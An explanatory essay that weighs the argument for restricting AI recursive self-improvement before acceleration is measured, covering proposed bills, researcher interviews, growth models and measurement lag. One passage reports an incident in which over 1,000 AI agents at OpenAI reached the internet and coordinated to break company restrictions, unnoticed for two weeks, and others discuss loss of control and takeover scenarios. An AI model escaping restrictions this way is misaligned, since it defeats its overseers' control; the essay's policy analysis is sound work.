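# The point-of-no-return argument for restricting AI self-improvement before acceleration is observed

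## What the argument says and who makes it

Supporters of the point-of-no-return argument hold that governments should act now to limit the use of AI systems to build better ones, before anyone has measured a dangerous acceleration, because people may be unable to stop it by the time it shows up in the data. In September 2026 two members of the US Congress introduced a bill along these lines, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, called for immediate limits. Some opponents don't expect a runaway acceleration, while others share the worry but would rather tie any limit to measurements.

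### Terms

AI research automation means AI systems doing some or all of the AI research and development work that people used to do, from writing code to choosing experiments. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), Anthropic announced in September that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. By "leading", the company meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, with people still supervising.

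Such automation can lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. The loop is partial while people still do some of the work and complete when they do none. Some AI companies use the term whenever AI helps improve models, while others reserve it for full autonomy. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that a kind of recursive self-improvement has gone on for years, since researchers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. A proposal to ban recursive self-improvement therefore means very little unless it specifies which kind it covers.

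An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Its supposed cause is recursive self-improvement, which could also run for a while and fade without producing an explosion.

A point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer change the outcome much, whether or not the harm has appeared. Suppose a driver passes a petrol station with fuel for 40 miles, not knowing that the next station is 60 miles on. For the first 20 miles, the driver can still turn round and get back. At mile 21, the driver can't reach either station, though the engine will run normally for another 19 miles. A warning light that comes on at mile 30 is accurate but too late to help.

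Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, applied the idea to AI. She argued that if people lost control of AI systems during an intelligence explosion, they could not regain it. She added that developers could cross the threshold without realising, because new models often have abilities that surprise the people who trained them. She also reported the contrary view of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who thinks a runaway is possible but a slow ramp is more likely, with AI gradually becoming more useful for AI research. A slow ramp might give people time to step in.

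### The premises

The full argument has five premises. Each could be false, and each entry below ends with the kind of finding that would refute that premise.

1. Once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, progress may accelerate sharply. "May" is enough here: a supporter need not think it likely. The premise fails if progress stays roughly steady while AI takes over more and more of the research, for instance because computing power runs short or new ideas get harder to find.
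2. Measurement lags behind the loop. Evaluators need time to build and run tests, and companies can keep their strongest systems in house. Evaluators could refute this by repeatedly detecting changes in the speed of research within weeks, while the changes were still small.
3. Human oversight weakens as the loop runs, since people check and understand a shrinking share of the work. A record of people catching and correcting AI errors just as reliably at high levels of automation as at low ones would count heavily against this.
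4. The response is slower than the loop. After a warning somebody has to decide on a limit, and then make it bind. A real case in which a government stopped such research within days, and could verify that it had stopped, would do much to refute the premise.
5. The harm cannot be undone, while people can lift a restriction that proves unneeded. This has two halves and either could give way. The harm might turn out to be containable, or the restriction might do lasting damage of its own, such as handing the lead to a less careful developer.

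The conclusion is that the restriction should come first.

The three middle premises are really about time, and a little notation shows how they hang together. Let D be the time between the first detectable sign of a dangerous acceleration and the point of no return. Let M be the delay before evaluators recognise the sign, and R the response time, meaning the delay between a recognised warning and a limit that actually binds. A limit that waits for evidence works only if

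M + R < D.

A fast loop makes D small, and so does weakening oversight, because people lose the means to intervene sooner. Poor measurement makes M large, and slow institutions make R large. A critic can therefore be right about measurement and still fail to refute the argument. If D is six months and a legislature needs two years, even perfect measurement wouldn't leave enough time to act. A critic who shows that D is long has mostly refuted the argument, because even clumsy measurement and slow lawmaking can fit inside a decade. Showing that the harm is reversible would also be enough, since there would then be no deadline to miss.

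### Where the argument comes from

The oldest part of the argument is the self-improvement loop, which I. J. Good, a British mathematician and former wartime codebreaker, described in his 1965 essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Such a machine would be the last invention people need make, he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He did not discuss the timing of any restriction.

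The idea came from the study of technology in general. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology's course early on, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy has come to depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Supporters of early restriction emphasize how hard it is to change course later, while critics expect a rule written before the harm is known to restrict the wrong thing. Collingridge advised preferring choices that stay easy to correct. That advice doesn't clearly favor either side, because supporters can reply that Congress can repeal a ban, and critics that companies can switch off a research system.

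The idea that the deadline falls before anything visible happens comes from Daniel Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He argued that people planning around AI risk should care about the day they can no longer reduce that risk much, which might come years before any AI holds political control. He gave three examples. In the first, a laboratory has safely contained a superhuman system, but nobody knows how to give it acceptable goals, and there is no time left to dissuade rivals who are about to build their own. In the second, weak and narrow AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition to slowing down becomes too strong. In the third, AI persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the risk seriously.

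Of these, only the contained superhuman system closely resembles a runaway research loop. The other two can happen at a moderate pace, so a point of no return does not require an intelligence explosion. That makes the concern broader but weakens the case for restricting AI self-improvement, because a limit on automating AI research would do little directly about persuasion tools already in use. Kokotajlo also allowed that influence over the future might be lost gradually over several years, and that this may have already begun. If so, there is no single deadline for a restriction, and a late one would still help, though less than an early one.

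### What people are asking for

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas have made the most sweeping proposal, a ban on artificial superintelligence. They announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. Their summary of the plan, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying it. Separately, the bill would pause work on advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

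The bill's list of "precursor" traits bears most directly on self-improvement. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile analysis by Del Schlangen, the bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six traits that could lead to superintelligence. The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. This is a very pure form of early restriction, because a prosecutor would have to prove that a system had the capacity but not that it had sped anything up.

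Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw systems already in use, because the sponsors' own press release described today's models as able to automate research to build smarter AI. Schlangen also notes that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the bill and is not defined. Congress could easily add a definition. The reach of the ban is harder to fix, because any threshold low enough to apply well before runaway self-improvement would probably also cover tools that people now use for ordinary work.

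The sponsors' stated reasons are more about AI companies' oversight and unkept safety promises than about acceleration. In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they pointed to an incident in July in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. The sponsors also complained that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to halt or pause if safety fell behind, but had taken no meaningful steps to honour the promise. The two-week delay is useful evidence for the premises about detection and oversight, but it doesn't show how fast a research loop would run.

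ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Narrower proposals followed. In November Casar spoke of a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might attract Republican support. Representative Ro Khanna of California had already planned a bill with a temporary ban on recursive AI, as reported in Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). A temporary ban is more consistent than a permanent one with the premise that people can lift an unneeded restriction.

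The Future of Life Institute wants companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have done the work needed to make it safe. Brakel (2026), who directs the institute's policy work, asked countries to press companies for these limits in *We must pressure AI companies* and credited the demand to Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights.

Türk had been speaking in terms of deadlines. On 7 September he called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety "before it is too late", as Raja (2026) reported in *Advanced AI could pose an "existential" threat, warns rights chief*. A week later he published an open letter that warned of a world "on the cusp of irreversible change" (The New Indian Express, *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*, 2026). The measures listed in Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential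 risks’* (2026) are more conventional. He wanted the states that host frontier companies to require incident reports, verify what AI systems can do and mandate human rights checks.

A limit "until the research is done" moves the burden of proof onto developers and can take effect without any measurement of acceleration. Someone would have to judge when the research is finished, but Brakel doesn't specify who in the short statement.

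Supporters of pre-set triggers would let the automation of AI research continue until some measurement reaches an agreed level. These triggers depend on reliable measurement, so some legislators want to work on that first. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, track AI self-improvement. Representative Pat Harrigan, who co-leads the bill, wants that understanding "before the technology outruns our ability to measure it". So he accepts that measurement could fall behind, and concludes that the government should put more effort into it. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

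Finally, some people want no special restriction on self-improvement. The Associated Press reported in September that President Trump had resisted calls for greater government oversight of AI, which put him at odds with several heads of AI companies. The argument for leaving self-improvement alone is that progress will probably continue as it has. AI has helped to build AI for years, as Thickstun observed, and experiments in having models train and improve new systems brought minor gains without big creative leaps. If that pattern holds, restricting self-improvement would give up useful research to prevent something that was not going to happen, and lawmakers can deal with actual harms as they arise.

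### What AI researchers think

The people who build these systems do not agree either. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 17 of the interviews, researchers said they feared that AI development would outrun people's ability to understand or control it, which is close to the premise about slow responses.

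The interviewees split over explosive progress, largely by employer. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively, but some technical scepticism about an explosion came up in 16 of the interviews. The most frequently mentioned constraint was a shortage of computing power. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough, for example in telling a very good research idea from a mediocre one.

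Each camp offered an explanation for the disagreement. Company researchers said they had seen earlier sceptical arguments fail first-hand. The sceptics answered that companies beholden to investors have reason to exaggerate, and one professor described criticism as part of academic culture. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is evidence of who is right. One researcher at a frontier company was an exception to the split and thought the change would be gradual and visible as it happened.

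The group also disagreed about red lines, which Field and colleagues defined as limits whose crossing should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Even supporters thought they would be hard to make work. One forecaster pointed out that the more concretely a regulator defines a line, the less closely it matches the abstract danger it stands for. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance. A former company researcher restated Collingridge's dilemma almost exactly, saying that a line set too early handicaps beneficial work but one set too late is useless when people need it. A researcher still at a frontier company expected AI to reach any near-term threshold without much happening, which would make the threshold look silly in hindsight. Almost everyone in the group favoured transparency, for example a duty to report how far a company has automated its research.

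These counts are rough, and the reasons people gave are more informative than the totals. Fewer than one in seven of those invited took part, ten of the 25 participants came through referrals and professional contacts, and one author coded the interviews alone, with an AI model sorting participants into categories for the charts. For a larger sample, Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which 53% of machine learning researchers gave at least even odds to an intelligence explosion, defined there as technological progress becoming more than ten times faster in under five years.

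### Two senses of "observed"

In November 2026, after those interviews, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated, as Reason reported, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. So in one sense people have now observed the acceleration, though it is partial and people still direct the process.

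In a self-sustaining acceleration, each new AI system would shorten the work of building the next, so the pace would keep increasing without additional human effort. A one-time doubling of pace, by contrast, turns ten years of work into five and then continues at the new speed. Nobody has shown that self-sustaining acceleration is happening.

The phrase "before acceleration is observed" can therefore no longer mean before the first measurable speed-up, which has already happened. Supporters can still ask for a limit before the speed-up becomes self-reinforcing, but METR's figure doesn't show how near that is, because a one-off gain and the first months of runaway acceleration could both look like a doubling.

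## How quickly AI-driven research could speed itself up

AI systems that do AI research will keep speeding it up only if each improvement adds more research capacity than the next improvement requires. Ideas usually get harder to find. In fields from computer hardware to agriculture, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. Published estimates differ on whether AI labour would grow fast enough to offset this. The answer affects how long people would have between a warning and a point of no return.

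### The feedback model

In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues set out the standard model in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group includes the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They consider a feedback loop that runs through software alone and hold the stock of chips fixed, because a company can use a better AI system for research almost at once, while new chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

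The model has one main equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is software quality, for example how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computing power (compute). The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A improves. E is effective research labour, counted in human researchers or their AI equivalents.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well extra researchers turn into extra progress. If λ is 1, doubling the workforce doubles the rate of improvement. If it is lower, the rate less than doubles, because some of the newcomers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas get to find. A team of fixed size could raise A by the same percentage every year if β were 0, but would add only the same absolute amount every year, a shrinking percentage, if β were 1.

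As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation, if the compute needed to run an AI researcher halves, a company can run twice as many on the same chips, so doubling A doubles E. Developers can also use software gains to make each system more capable instead of reducing the compute it needs. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective workforce would still grow in proportion to A, though they call this potentially questionable. On that assumption, E = kA in both cases, where k is a constant. The workforce would be large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, provided expert-level systems need about as much compute to run as today's.

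Putting kA in place of E gives

dA/dt = c · A^(1 + λ − β)

where c is another constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c · A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, growth gets faster as software improves. If λ is smaller, growth slows and the loop fades, even though AI is doing all the work. Researchers usually write the condition as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

r = λ/β

The parameter r is roughly the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and continues at a steady rate when r is exactly 1.

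In their worked example, Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39 and r is about 1.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first takes 4.5 months, because software improvements alone have recently doubled the efficiency of AI training about that often. The second then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth only about 16 days. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. Those nine take about 17 months, after which a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

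### How much time a warning leaves

The same equation gives the date at which progress reaches any other pace. The calculation below is an extension of the model and does not come from Chan and colleagues. Let g be the pace multiple, here the growth rate of A divided by its value at the moment of full automation. Solving the equation shows that the pace reaches g times its starting value after

t = T(1 − 1/g), where T = 4.5 months ÷ (1 − 2^−(λ−β))

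With λ − β at 0.39, T is about 19 months. The formula gives an infinite pace at month T, which is impossible, so it must break down before then. It is useful for the earlier months, when the pace takes half of T to double and another four-tenths of T to reach ten times its starting level.

| Pace compared with the start | Month reached if λ−β = 0.39 | Software gain needed | Month reached if λ−β = 0.1 | Software gain needed |
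|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 9.5 | 6-fold | 34 | 1,000-fold |
| 5 times | 15 | 62-fold | 54 | 10 million-fold |
| 10 times | 17 | 370-fold | 60 | 10 billion-fold |

Suppose, for illustration, that a doubled pace is the first sign evaluators could detect, and that people lose the means to intervene at a tenfold pace. The time D between the first sign and the point of no return would be 7.6 months with λ − β at 0.39. With λ − β at 0.1, T is about 67 months and D is 27 months, long enough for some legislatures to pass a law. Yet with β still at 1.01, the two cases correspond to r values of 1.39 and 1.10, which researchers can't reliably tell apart with existing data.

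The 370-fold software gain in the table is large but has a precedent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. A ten-billion-fold gain has no comparable precedent, and software might reach its physical limits first. So if r is only slightly above 1, the loop may never reach a tenfold pace.

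The timing also depends on λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce more than doubles progress, whereas economists usually cap λ at 1 to allow for duplicated work. Steady past growth can be used to estimate the ratio of λ to β, but not either number separately. If r stays at 1.39 and λ is set to 1, T lengthens to about 26 months and the pace reaches tenfold at month 23.

The length of the first doubling matters just as much, because T is proportional to it. If partial automation had already cut the first doubling to 2.25 months by the time AI took over the research completely, T would be 9.5 months. But people would then have had a warning before full automation, because the pace would have doubled while they were still doing some of the research.

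### Estimates of r

The figures for λ and β come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and compared its growth with that of software efficiency in three subfields of AI. Their 90% intervals for r were 0.73 to 2.09 in computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 1.07 to 3.21 in language models. The central estimates, which ran from about 1.2 to 1.9, favour acceleration, but two of the three intervals extend well below 1.

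Ho and Whitfill are sceptical of these numbers. A count of language-model papers misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections, a design feature of modern language models inspired by work in computer vision. They also measured research inputs using OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. By this measure, inputs grew slightly faster than software efficiency, which puts r just under 1. The measure leaves out the academic research OpenAI drew on, and including it would probably raise r.

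Chan and colleagues add that the historical data come from years when compute grew very fast. Some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on the extra chips. If so, r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and counting them would raise r.

A newer estimate comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), by an economist at the research organisation GovAI. Tadepalli objects to treating research labour as a single quantity. The usual models do this, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces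 on tasks AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

A self-sustaining loop needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and faster progress in one can't make up for a shortfall in the other. If only efficiency improves, companies get ever more AI labour, but it has to wait for people to do the tasks that AI can't. If only capability improves, companies spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

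Tadepalli estimated returns of 3.45 for capability progress (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency progress (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), with a threshold of 1 for each. Both met the threshold in 49% of 200,000 simulated combinations of inputs. This is not a 49% chance of an explosion, because Tadepalli chose the input ranges to span the published evidence and the model leaves out any shortage of chips for training and experiments.

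Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

These results support the argument's first premise, that progress may accelerate sharply, but they are much too imprecise to show how many months the acceleration would take.

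### Whether computing power would run short

Testing an idea in AI usually means training models, which takes chips that the basic equation leaves out. Better researchers might need fewer chips, for example because they can learn enough from small experiments. But if every serious idea has to be tested at close to full size, millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

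In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to study how easily compute and research labour can replace each other. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so a company that could easily replace one with the other should have shifted heavily towards compute. Economists measure this ease of replacement with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). The two inputs can readily replace each other if σ is above 1, while extra labour is useless without extra compute if σ is 0.

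Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 when they counted raw compute. When they instead counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, their estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Those results lead to opposite conclusions. If σ is above 1, an explosion still happens when λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

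The data are too limited to show which version is right, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption keeps the number of near-full-size experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate based on experiments could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which about 90% of its research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

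Ho and Whitfill considered the intermediate case, where σ is exactly 1. They estimated that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, so only a third of r still counts when the supply of chips is fixed. That brings all their central estimates below 1.

AI-driven research could accelerate greatly before a shortage of compute stops the loop. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies AI transitions, uses a standard formula in which σ, a measure of how easily labour can replace compute, is about 0.83. Unlimited AI labour would then make software progress about 30 times faster before the lack of chips prevented further acceleration. That would be far faster than most governments could keep up with, though it isn't an explosion in the mathematical sense.

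The size of this boost depends heavily on σ. If the formula gives compute and labour equal weight, unlimited labour can multiply output by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)). That is 32 times at a σ of 0.83, but 4 times at 0.67 and only 2 times at 0.5. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing. A critic who argues that limited compute will constrain the speed-up therefore needs to show that σ is well below 1.

A shortage of compute for the final training runs might also slow this acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that software advances have mostly helped very large models. If that continues, AI researchers could develop excellent training methods but have to wait for more chips to benefit from them.

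Data might also run short. Chan and colleagues note that the supply of text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have addressed this by having models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that work. This method suits AI research because software can quickly check whether a change has made training faster. It suits biology much less because many of the checks take place in a laboratory.

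### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

If AI does 95% of the research and people do the rest, the whole process may still move only as fast as the people do. Tadepalli tried to measure how quickly the human share shrinks, using METR's time horizon. The horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. Combining it with the spread of task lengths in METR's test set, Tadepalli calculated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The remainder never quite reaches zero, but it can shrink fast enough for progress to keep accelerating, so an intelligence explosion could happen before full automation.

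In this calculation, Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task below a certain length and none above it. But some short tasks may still be hard for AI, such as judging which of two ideas is worth a month of work. If AI research contains many of these, the capability estimate is too high.

In July 2026 the economists Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek examined the problem for software and hardware research together. According to Chan and colleagues, they found that automation could in principle set off an intelligence explosion even if some tasks stayed hard to automate, as long as it advanced fast enough in both fields. Such tasks are therefore not a decisive objection. But nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard, so the finding doesn't show that automation would advance fast enough.

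In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also consider effects beyond AI companies, writing that abundant machine intelligence could greatly boost other technologies and the production of goods. A richer economy can pay for more chips, which would relieve the shortage of compute. But building data centres takes time, so this wider feedback loop would probably give people more warning than one driven by software alone.

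AI could also accelerate for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case where AI improves only one part of the training process. If that part accounts for half the cost, even reducing its cost to nothing would only double overall efficiency. They think such growth spurts are likely, because AI is better at improvements that a computer can check quickly, such as making existing code run faster, than at inventing new model designs.

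### How much research can happen at once

Even if every research task were automated and chips were plentiful, ten thousand AI researchers couldn't finish in an hour what takes one researcher ten thousand hours, because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No matter how many engineers arrive to help, its productivity won't double in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

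In the usual equation, dA/dt can be arbitrarily high with enough researchers. Trammell adds a ceiling on how much labour a project can use at one time. Better tools, such as software that coordinates large teams of AI agents, raise the ceiling. If the tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than AI technology as a whole, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

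Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and argues that AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people because new copies can start with everything existing ones know and can share code and results without years of training. But AIs currently tend to think alike, which could slow research. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

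Nobody has measured how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and recording when additional agents stop helping. Until someone does this, we can infer less about timing from a value of r above 1 than the reader might expect from the 17-month example.

### Generation time

The basic equation also treats feedback as continuous, as if every small improvement immediately made the researchers better. In practice, an improvement has to be built into a new system before it can help produce the next improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) considers this delay, called the generation time, a neglected part of the problem. It might be seconds for a change to the software around a model, months for a new training run and decades for a new way of making chips.

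When r is above 1 in the basic model, the graph of A over time rises towards a vertical line, or asymptote, at month T. Ord showed that this requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. If each trip round the loop takes at least a week, only a limited number of trips can happen before any given date, and each adds a limited amount, so growth can be very fast but never becomes vertical.

For growth to reach a vertical asymptote, infinitely many rounds of self-improvement would have to fit into a finite time. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined computers that design faster computers. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, infinitely many doublings take four years in total. The times have to shrink fast enough for their total to stay finite. If the rounds took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4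 and so on, the total would grow without limit and there would be no asymptote.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. The default form of an explosion is therefore faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote. Growth might speed up while AI shortens generation times, continue at a high but steady percentage rate once they can't get any shorter, and level off as the systems approach some limit.

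Ord uses the letter r differently, for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β. Both versions of r pass 1 when λ equals β. In the example above, both are 1.39 only because β is so close to 1. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, r is 2 for Chan and colleagues and 1.5 for Ord.

Long training runs are the most obvious limit on generation time. A run can take three months or more, while the third doubling in the worked example already takes less than that. If the pace changed only once every three months, when a new generation of AI takes over, the same numbers would put it past twofold at month 12 instead of month 9.5 and at tenfold at month 21 instead of month 17. Changing the pace in steps removes the asymptote, which makes a huge difference to the mathematics but gives people only about four more months before the tenfold pace.

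Companies might also avoid the wait for new training runs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* suggests that more efficient algorithms could make training runs and experiments progressively shorter. Developers can also keep improving a trained model instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either approach can go.

The pace of progress could become dangerous without an explosion. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would deliver a decade of ordinary progress every year. Someone who shows that growth won't become vertical, or that r is below 1, still has to explain why the feedback loop would fade before the pace became unmanageable.

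### How close current gains are to the threshold

The estimates of r mostly describe a future in which AI does all the research. In a paper that first appeared in July 2026, Cunningham and colleagues asked whether today's partial automation is already enough for self-sustaining acceleration without more people or chips.

Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is the return to research effort, which they set at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how strongly AI capabilities respond to better software, which they estimate at 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. The third is how much research productivity rises with each extra point on the index. Given the first two values, the product exceeds 1 if productivity rises by more than 1/6.5, or about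 15%, per point. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive Anthropic models, are one point apart.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the rise in engineers' productivity by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that scores 16 points lower. Early studies found no clear benefit to engineers who used AI, but by 2026 Anthropic's engineers were reporting that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so Cunningham and colleagues concluded that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself. To reach 15% per point, the engineers would have had to become about 11 times as productive.

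The true figure is probably lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and a doubling of productivity would amount to only 4% per point. The threshold is uncertain too, since their paper also lists an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold each year rather than threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate.

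The trend in research gains matters more than the average gain. Cunningham and colleagues expect each new point of capability to add more to research than the last. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, for example, raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, and Chan and colleagues think gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold for it.

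In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calculation a very loose first draft. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The missing figures, which few people outside the companies have seen, include how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems.

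## Whether the speed-up can be measured in time

METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled is the best test so far of the argument's second premise, that measurement lags behind the feedback loop. METR found the acceleration before it had led to any catastrophe. But it judged that the company might have crossed its own warning level by July, nearly four months earlier. METR also could not publish most of its evidence.

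### Signs of an acceleration

Some signs of an acceleration change before the pace of AI progress does, and others lag behind it. Benchmark scores lag because faster research first has to produce a better training method, then developers have to build it into a model, and then evaluators have to test the model. Evaluators also need scores from several models, because a single score can't show how fast progress is.

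Suppose that scores used to rise ten points a year, and that any one model can land three points off the trend by luck. If the pace doubles, scores will be only 2.5 points above the old trend after three months, a gap that luck could produce in a single model. After six months the gap is five points, but distinguishing a steeper trend from a one-time jump requires scores from more models.

Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so anyone who tests only public models sees the change even later. Including Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the company's estimated pace multiple from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). From the public models alone, a sceptic could still argue that there had been one jump and no change in the trend.

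Public benchmarks also show little about why progress speeds up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results and compared how well each predicted later ones. It found strong evidence of acceleration by April in three of the four capability measures. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress even if people do all the research, so this result is not evidence of a feedback loop.

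The share of research that AI performs is a leading indicator, because it can rise well before the pace does. Anthropic published its 26% figure in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with data on how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its compute. Such a share is hard to convert into a speed. If AI did 26% of the old workload instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would run at most 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps with tasks that people lead, or smaller, if the work that AI took over had never held the research up.

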